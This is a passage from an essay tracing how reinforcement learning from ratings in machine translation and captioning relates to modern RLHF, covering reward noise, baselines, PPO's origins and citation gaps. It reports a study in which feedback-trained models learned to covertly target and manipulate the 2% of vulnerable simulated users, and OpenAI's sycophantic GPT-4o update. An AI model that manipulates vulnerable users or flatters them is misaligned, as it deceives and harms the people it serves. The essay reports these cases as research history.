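Later translation researchers could use better estimators of translation quality that already existed. In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) found that COMET metrics, which are trained on human annotations, were more suitable as rewards than BLEU. One version of COMET needs no reference translation and worked surprisingly well, so a system could in principle train on source sentences alone.

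### Star ratings on eBay

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used ratings from actual eBay customers. Visitors to the company's Spanish site could rate machine-translated product titles from one to five stars. eBay had collected 148,000 ratings of about 69,000 titles, and half of the titles had five stars.

The customers' ratings barely reflected translation quality. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the same titles, their scores had a correlation of −0.05 with the customers'. For example, customers gave one star to a translated title for bean seeds that the experts rated 4.66. The customers may have been rating the product, its picture or the purchase. The experts also hardly agreed with one another, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.12.

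The next table shows what happened when the team trained an English–Spanish model that had never seen product titles.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.38 |
| Reinforcement learning from the star ratings | 28.19 |
| The same with randomly reassigned ratings | 28.19 |
| Five-star translations treated as references | 34.35 |
| A random selection of the same size treated as references | 34.16 |
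| All logged translations treated as references | 34.47 |

The method in the last three rows, which Kreutzer's team call bandit-to-supervised conversion, uses the scores only to select translations, then trains on the selected ones as if a human had written them. Selecting by score gained six points, but random selection did almost as well. The model was learning from the output of eBay's existing system, which was better at product titles, and the star ratings contributed almost nothing. This became clear only through comparison with a control whose reward carried no information, as in the constant-reward experiment of 2019.

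Customers' searches were more informative. When someone searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and showed their titles in Spanish. The team took the titles that customers clicked on and rewarded the translation system for each word that matched the original query. A customer who typed "candado" for a lock would presumably rather see that word in the title than "cerradura", the word the system used.

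This reward raised the share of query words found in the titles to 68.1%, from 63.2% when the model only imitated the logged translations. BLEU rose only from 34.39 to 34.52, so the reward mainly taught the model to use the customers' vocabulary. The team had to keep likelihood training in the objective, because without it the model would have learned to write only query words.

### Logs from a system that never explores

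The system trained in the eBay experiment also had to learn from translations that a different system had chosen, a difficulty that better ratings would not have removed. Companies rarely let a live system learn directly from its users, because malicious or misread feedback could quickly make it worse. Instead, they store the ratings and use them later to train a new system.

This works if the old system sometimes varied its output. Suppose it showed translation A to 90 of 100 users and translation B to the other 10, with average scores of 0.5 and 0.8. To estimate how a system that always shows B would do, we multiply each score for B by 1/0.1, or 10, and ignore the scores for A. The estimate is 10 × 10 × 0.8/100, or 0.8. In general, with μ as the old system's probabilities and T logged translations, the estimate is

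$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x_t)}{\mu(y_t|x_t)}$$

Commercial translation systems always show their most probable translation, so users never rate the alternatives. Without those ratings, there is nothing to reweight, and no formula can recover what users would have thought of the other translations. Kreutzer and colleagues, in their 2020 overview, cite proofs from 2008 and 2010 that learning without exploration is impossible in general. Language partly eases this problem because the same words appear in many sentences. If users rate a word badly in one context and well in another, a model may learn where to use it.

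A second problem comes from rewards that are never negative. When μ is 1, the formula is the average over the logged translations of the reward times the new model's probability for that translation. It is highest when every logged translation with a reward above zero has a probability of 1, so training raises the probability of a translation rated 0.1 as well as one rated 0.9.

Dividing by the sum of the probabilities helps. For two logged translations of different sentences, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 and probabilities p₁ and p₂, the objective becomes

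$$\frac{0.9\,p_1+0.1\,p_2}{p_1+p_2}$$

This is 0.5 if both probabilities are 1 and approaches 0.9 as p₂ falls towards zero, so the model now gains by making the bad translation less likely. Subtracting a baseline also helps. A third remedy is to train a reward estimator on the log and use it to score translations that users never saw. The 2020 overview recommends first learning such an estimator as a promising approach, but warns that nobody had yet measured the bias it might introduce. Gao, Schulman and Hilton later measured a closely related problem, over-optimization, in RLHF.

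### From filtered logs to ranked fine-tuning

RLHF researchers also use scores to select training examples. RAFT (2023) samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the one the reward model ranks highest, and fine-tunes the language model on it. Ahmadian and colleagues, who include Kreutzer, point out that such methods use the same trick as bandit-to-supervised conversion, and cite the eBay study. RAFT already existed by then, so this citation shows only that they saw the resemblance. They also cite the 2017 bandit translation papers when they treat a whole answer as a single action, which shows that this formulation passed from translation to RLHF.

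RAFT has an important advantage over the eBay method because it compares answers to the same prompt, whereas eBay had one rated translation per title and could only keep or discard it. But both methods ignore the information in low-scoring outputs. With four samples per prompt, RAFT's win rate averaged 59.5% over the three settings in *Back to Basics*, compared with 61.9% for RLOO, which learns from all four. With two samples, RAFT averaged 56.1% and RLOO 61.3%.

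RAFT's performance also fell more than RLOO's when Ahmadian's team added random errors to the reward. Suppose two answers have true rewards of 1 and 0, and each reward gets a random error with a standard deviation of 3, one of the levels they tested. The worse answer then ranks first 41% of the time, and RAFT trains on it as fully as it would on the better one. RLOO gets the order wrong just as often, but its updates depend on the size of the difference between the rewards, which is correct on average.

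### Noise in preference data

Inconsistent labels are still common. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of the labels are wrong in HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and 48% in SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes. If 48% of two-way labels were wrong at random, correct labels would barely outnumber wrong ones and the data would be almost useless. These estimates probably count many close calls as errors, and the paper describes label noise in preference data as ambiguous. It also notes that unclear prompts cause more disagreement, so the errors are spread unevenly, whereas most early simulations spread them evenly.

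Raters can disagree without making an error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that raters may interpret a text differently or hold different values, and that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. The choice of filter therefore matters. In the 2018 translation study, dropping raters who contradicted themselves would have kept a consistent minority view, while dropping disputed translations would have removed the cases where that view appeared.

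*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the further problem that people sometimes answer without having a preference. A reward model cannot directly distinguish these answers from considered ones.

### Thumbs-up signals from chatbot users

Chatbot users also give feedback in their follow-up messages, such as when they ask for a correction. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for this feedback in two large collections of conversations. Training a model on the content of the feedback, as well as whether it was positive, improved its performance on short questions written by people but not on longer, more complex ones.

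The evaluation may partly explain such mixed results. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise their answers with and without seeing the user's feedback. Revisions that used the feedback fixed the problem significantly more often. But when the fix was possible only with the feedback, language models acting as judges often preferred the answer that was still wrong. The experiment shows that feedback helps a model revise an answer, which is easier than learning something general from many users' reactions.

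*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots in production, describes a cautious use of these signals. The developers trained models to predict many user reactions but kept only the two that predict whether the user will continue the conversation and whether they will give a thumbs-up. They used these predictions to select answers for further training, much as in bandit-to-supervised conversion. They called effective reinforcement learning from user signals an open research question.

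The 2017 simulation did not include users who reward manipulation, which is one reason for caution. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave positive feedback when manipulated. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

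Training can reward manipulation even when only 2% of users are vulnerable to it. Suppose manipulation raises a vulnerable user's score by 0.5 and lowers anyone else's by 0.1. Manipulating everyone changes the average score by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.1, or −0.088, so training discourages it. Manipulating only the vulnerable users raises the average by 0.01, so training rewards a model that can recognize them from what they write and manipulate only them. The increase is so small that this would be hard to detect from the average score.

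OpenAI met a milder version of this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

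OpenAI changed several things at once and gave only an early assessment of the cause, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up rewards. It gives clearer evidence about evaluation. Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model with a small group of users and looked at measures that included thumbs-up ratings. The test therefore shared a bias with the reward, a risk that Ziegler's team had pointed out in 2019. The users liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

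OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing its release. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over behavioral problems even when user tests look good.

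## How the findings reached RLHF researchers, and why some did not

Findings from translation and captioning reached RLHF researchers unevenly, which is unsurprising if a warning can get lost even inside one company. When OpenAI launched the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025, it ran into a risk that Ziegler and colleagues had described at the company six years earlier. Citations, shared code and author lists give some evidence of which translation and captioning findings reached RLHF researchers, and how.

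### What OpenAI took from earlier work

Ziegler's team knew the earlier research well. Their introduction mentions a "long literature" on reinforcement learning for language and cites Ranzato's experiment, Google's translation system and Paulus's summarizer as examples of rewards computed by a formula. It also cites Nguyen's work with simulated raters, Kreutzer's work on human ratings of translations, and work by Jaques and her colleagues on melodies and chatbots.

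Many of these citations are only background. The next table separates them from the works that supplied something specific.

| Earlier work | What the 2019 paper took from it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues, 2017 and 2019 | The KL penalty | The paper names them as its source |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Asking people to choose between outputs | The paper names them as its source |
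| OpenAI's public library of reinforcement learning programs, 2017 | The PPO program, with default values for many settings | Shared code |
| Paulus and colleagues, 2017 | A reason to distrust ROUGE as a reward | A quotation in the argument |
| Ranzato, Google, Nguyen, Kreutzer | Nothing identifiable | Background citations |

The introduction's survey of earlier rewards includes no work on image captioning, such as self-critical training. PPO already used a critic as its baseline, so OpenAI had no immediate need for another.

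Some ideas would probably have appeared in RLHF even if its researchers had taken nothing from earlier work. Ziegler and colleagues mention a concurrent study in which Böhm and others also learned a reward for summaries from human ratings and then optimized it with reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper again cited Paulus's team, but the 2024 GRPO paper credited no earlier work for its baseline.

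### PPO's route from games and robots

PPO came to language models from a different line of research. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) traces it back to conservative policy iteration, a method that Kakade and Langford published in 2002. A program learns which actions are good from the situations that its current policy leads to. If the policy changes a lot at once, it leads to different situations, where those lessons may be wrong. Conservative policy iteration therefore mixes only a small share α of the improved policy π′ into the current one:

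$$\pi_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\pi'$$

If the current policy chooses an action 10% of the time, the improved policy always chooses it, and α is 0.1, the new policy chooses it 19% of the time. In 2015, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) replaced the mixing with a limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. PPO followed in 2017 and usually uses clipping for a similar effect. Its developers tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

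Langford also co-wrote SEARN, the algorithm that Ranzato's team credited. SEARN mixes each new classifier into its policy in much the same way. MIXER and PPO therefore have a common ancestor, although PPO did not reach RLHF through MIXER.

Training a language model with PPO and a KL penalty therefore imposes two limits. Clipping came from this line of research, and the penalty came from Jaques's work. Ahmadian and colleagues later removed clipping but kept the penalty, while DAPO kept clipping and removed the penalty.

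Several of the people who built RLHF already worked with algorithms of this kind. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the 2019 paper and the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, whose experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. John Schulman, who was first author on the TRPO and PPO papers, later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Ziegler's team give no reason in the 2019 paper for choosing PPO over REINFORCE. The most likely reason is that OpenAI had developed PPO and had a working implementation of it.

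Ahmadian and colleagues write that PPO then became the standard choice because the most influential early RLHF papers used it. PPO is memory-intensive, since it can require loading four models at once: the policy, the frozen starting model, the critic and the reward model. They think PPO's safeguards are better suited to games and robot control than to tuning a pretrained language model.

By 2019, captioning researchers had used REINFORCE with a simple baseline for about three years, and translation researchers had found that a learned baseline made no significant difference. Neither the practice nor the finding seems to have influenced the choice of algorithm for RLHF until 2024.

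### People who worked in both periods

Julia Kreutzer is the clearest personal link between the two periods. She co-wrote the 2017 paper on bandit learning for neural translation, the 2018 studies of human ratings, and the 2021 reply to Choshen's team on peakiness. In 2024 she co-wrote *Back to Basics*, which argued for returning from PPO to REINFORCE.

That paper cites the bandit translation work and responds explicitly to the early papers that had found REINFORCE too noisy for text, including Ranzato's and Bahdanau's. A team without a translation researcher could have made the same argument, but might not have known which objections to address.

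Other researchers also moved between these subjects:

- Hal Daumé co-wrote SEARN in 2009 and the study of simulated translation raters in 2017.
- Dzmitry Bahdanau was the first author of the 2016 paper on training a critic for translation, and co-wrote *Sequence Tutor*, one of the two sources of the KL penalty in RLHF.
- Leshem Choshen, who led the 2019 work on peakiness, co-wrote a 2026 study of what chatbots can learn from user feedback.

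Wojciech Zaremba co-wrote the MIXER paper and was one of OpenAI's founders, but this does not prove that the paper's findings were passed on to RLHF researchers there. Ziegler's team cite MIXER only as background. Zaremba may have discussed it with colleagues in conversations that citations would not show.

Credit can also get lost as a method spreads. The chain of citations behind the leave-one-out baseline was unbroken from 2016 to 2024, but Yue's team in 2025 and Huang and colleagues in 2026 cite only *Back to Basics* for RLOO. A reader who follows that citation will still find Ranzato, Bahdanau, Nguyen and Kreutzer named in the paper's text.

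### What papers from 2025 and 2026 cite

Five early papers are especially relevant to current work on reasoning models: Ranzato's on MIXER, Rennie's on self-critical training, Caccia's on language GANs, Choshen's on peakiness, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer's reply. The next table lists six recent papers and shows which of these five each one cites. One of the six, *RIVAL* (2025), presents an adversarial training method for machine translation.

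| Recent paper | Subject | Citations of the five early papers |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Entropy collapse | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Diversity collapse and overtraining | None |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Loss of variety after tuning | None in the main text |
| Yue and colleagues | Pass@k before and after RLVR | Neither Choshen nor Kiegeland and Kreutzer |
| Shao and colleagues, on spurious rewards | Random and wrong rewards | Choshen |
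| *RIVAL* | Translation | Kiegeland and Kreutzer |

This selection is small and hand-picked, so it is weak evidence of how common such citations are in general. But the subjects are close to the early findings, so the gaps are more notable than they would be in a random sample.

Two of the reference lists also consist mostly of recent work. Huang's paper has 41 references, of which 28 date from 2024 or later and only six from before 2020. Five of those six are about general reinforcement learning, and the sixth introduced distillation. The paper by Chen and colleagues has 47 references, of which 36 date from 2024 or later and five from before 2020. Three of those five are about statistics, including a 1922 paper by R. A. Fisher. The other two are the PPO paper and a 2016 paper on AI safety.

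The researchers did look for predecessors. Huang and colleagues write that classical reinforcement learning had long recognized the loss of entropy and diversity, and cite a 2019 paper on entropy in policy optimization. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes rewarding entropy as an early idea from traditional reinforcement learning, citing work from 2016 and 2018.

These are legitimate precedents, and some are older than Choshen's paper. But Choshen's constant-reward experiment was a closer match because it studied the effect in text generation.

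Papers on diversity cite more recent work. Chen and colleagues state that RLHF has "long been observed" to reduce the variety of outputs, and cite two papers that they date to 2024. One of these, Kirk and Mediratta's study, is also the earliest source on diversity in RLHF that Karouzos and colleagues cite. Neither paper mentions the language GAN research of 2018.

### Possible reasons for the gaps

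Ranzato's, Caccia's and Choshen's papers all appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference where researchers also present work on RLHF and RLVR. This is evidence against the common explanation that the earlier work belonged to a different research community. If separate conferences were the cause, machine learning researchers would miss papers from language and vision conferences but know those from their own, which is not the pattern here.

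Whether a paper draws on the earlier work seems to depend more on its subject than on where it appeared. *RIVAL*, which is about translation, cites Kiegeland and Kreutzer, the eBay study and Nguyen's simulated raters, so translation researchers were still using these papers in 2025. Language researchers do not always draw on the earlier work, however. Karouzos and colleagues use language research for several of their measures of variety, but not the GAN work.

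Changes in vocabulary may have hidden some of the connections. Choshen's team called the narrowing "peakiness", and GAN researchers called a related problem "mode collapse". Papers on reasoning models use "entropy collapse", "diversity collapse" and "sharpening", and Chen and colleagues also report "reasoning boundary shrinkage" and "capability boundary collapse". A search for the newer terms could easily miss a paper about peakiness.

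The evidence is mixed on whether vocabulary was the main obstacle. If it was, later papers should have credited the findings that kept their names. A 2026 paper that uses the term "exposure bias" does cite earlier work for it. But the GRPO paper did not credit earlier uses of other samples as a baseline, even though the word "baseline" has hardly changed since 1992.

Huang and colleagues also say they used generative AI tools to retrieve and summarize related work. Such tools can match papers by meaning as well as by wording, so the change of terms should have mattered less. Huang and colleagues still cited none of the five early papers. This is only one case, and they do not say what they asked the tools to find.

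Researchers might also know the old results and consider them out of date. The networks of 2015 were tiny by current standards, so it is reasonable to doubt that results from them still hold. Researchers who thought this would probably mention the earlier findings and say why they no longer apply. Ahmadian and colleagues did, but most of the papers in the table do not mention the findings.

Some of the old results should also remain relevant for a long time. The effect of a constant reward follows from sampling and the softmax function, which large models still use, although the size of the effect depends on how they are trained.

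The success of RLHF may have made the early pessimism look simply wrong. Choshen's team had concluded that reinforcement learning would probably help only when a translation model was already nearly correct, but a few years later reinforcement learning helped produce ChatGPT. If so, we would expect researchers to have kept the useful components and forgotten the warnings. They did keep the KL penalty, rewards learned from people and the leave-one-out baseline, and recent papers seldom cite the warnings about peakiness and GAN evaluation.

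Paulus's warning about ROUGE is an important exception, but unlike warnings that only made a result harder to believe, it supported what OpenAI wanted to do next.

Software probably strengthens this tendency. A programmer can add a KL penalty or a baseline to a training library, and later users benefit without reading where it came from. Chen and colleagues, for example, used the verl library and followed the training practice of a 2025 paper. But to run a constant-reward control, a library's users still have to know about it or think of it themselves.

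Another possible reason is that researchers have an incentive to present their results as new. This is hard to test, because a reference list looks the same whether researchers ignored an earlier paper or had never heard of it. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is a useful test case because it describes a cause of slow learning as "yet unnoticed" but cites Kiegeland and Kreutzer.

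They prove that the average update for a prompt is close to zero whenever the model's possible answers earn nearly the same reward, even if all those answers are poor. For a model that writes a single token, the proof is short. It starts from the average REINFORCE update for the logit of token i, $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$, which is the token's probability times the gap between its reward and the average. Since no probability is greater than 1, $p_i^2\le p_i$, and therefore

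$$\|\nabla J\|^2=\sum_i p_i^2(r_i-\bar r)^2\le\sum_i p_i(r_i-\bar r)^2=\mathrm{Var}(r)$$

The gradient can therefore be no larger than the standard deviation of the reward. If one answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and gets a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0, that limit is 0.01. For longer texts, the theorem's limit is the standard deviation raised to the two-thirds power, multiplied by factors for the length of the text and the network's sensitivity to its parameters.

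Choshen's simulation had already shown that a rare good token is slow to gain probability. Razin and colleagues added a general bound and measured how often the problem occurs. On three of seven datasets, a considerable number of prompts had almost no variation in reward, although their average reward was low. For some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

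Razin's team also discuss previously known causes of vanishing gradients and show that one of them, a nearly deterministic model, is a special case of the cause they identify. Their claim to novelty therefore seems fair for the theorem, but less so for the slow learning it explains. An incentive to look original may still affect other papers, but this paper is not evidence of that.

The amount of recent work may explain more of the gaps than any of these reasons. About three quarters of the references in the two lists above date from 2024 or later. Pan and colleagues collected more than 250 papers from a little over three years for their survey of rewards for reasoning. Their search covered ACL and EMNLP, two leading language conferences, as well as the machine learning ones, but it excluded the early translation papers because it only went back to January 2022. With so many new papers, researchers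 may remember older work mostly when it has become a named algorithm or a standard test.

### How published histories tell the story

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) starts the modern history of RLHF with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which held that a good decision depends on probabilities as well as outcomes. It continues through Bentham's attempt to measure pleasure and pain, control theory in the 1950s and 1960s, and programs that learned to play games. Its account of RLHF for language models starts with a 2018 proposal for learning rewards from people and the 2019 paper by Ziegler's team, and leaves out the systems that researchers had trained on BLEU and ROUGE.

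This omission matters for Lambert and colleagues' argument because they want to identify assumptions that RLHF inherited from older fields, including the assumption that a higher measured reward means better behavior. Google's translation team and Paulus's team had tested that assumption on text in 2016 and 2017, and their results counted against it.

The paper does point out a different gap, which is that work on RLHF seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning, a closely related problem in which a reward is inferred from observed behavior. It attributes this mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable method. The same explanation would fit the omission of the translation work, because OpenAI's path led from robots and Atari games to language models.

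The 2025 edition of Lambert's textbook calls the earliest period "Origins to 2018: RL on Preferences". That heading excludes MIXER, whose reward was a formula, but does not obviously exclude Kreutzer's 2018 study, which trained a reward estimator on people's comparisons of translations. Lambert also co-wrote the 2025 paper on spurious rewards that cites Choshen, so at least one early paper reached a project he worked on at about the same time.

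Translation researchers wrote more about their own field. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, some of whom worked at the translation company Unbabel, surveys ways of using human feedback to improve text generation. It discusses Kreutzer's experiments alongside OpenAI's, and cites Paulus's team on metrics that become unreliable when models optimize them too hard.

Their survey groups work by type of method instead of by date. For example, it puts Kreutzer's training on well-rated translations in the same category as OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was trained partly on model outputs that people had rated highest. This grouping shows that the two methods are alike, but not whether one influenced the other. Because the survey is about human feedback, what researchers learned from rewards such as BLEU also falls mostly outside its categories.

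Short histories in technical papers can further confuse the order of events. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) counts the translation papers by Nguyen and Kreutzer among the first uses of RLHF on language, although Nguyen's raters were simulated. It also wrongly states that Christiano's 2017 paper combined human feedback with PPO. Christiano and colleagues used TRPO for the simulated robots and an actor-critic method for the Atari games. They posted their paper in June 2017, a month before the PPO paper appeared.
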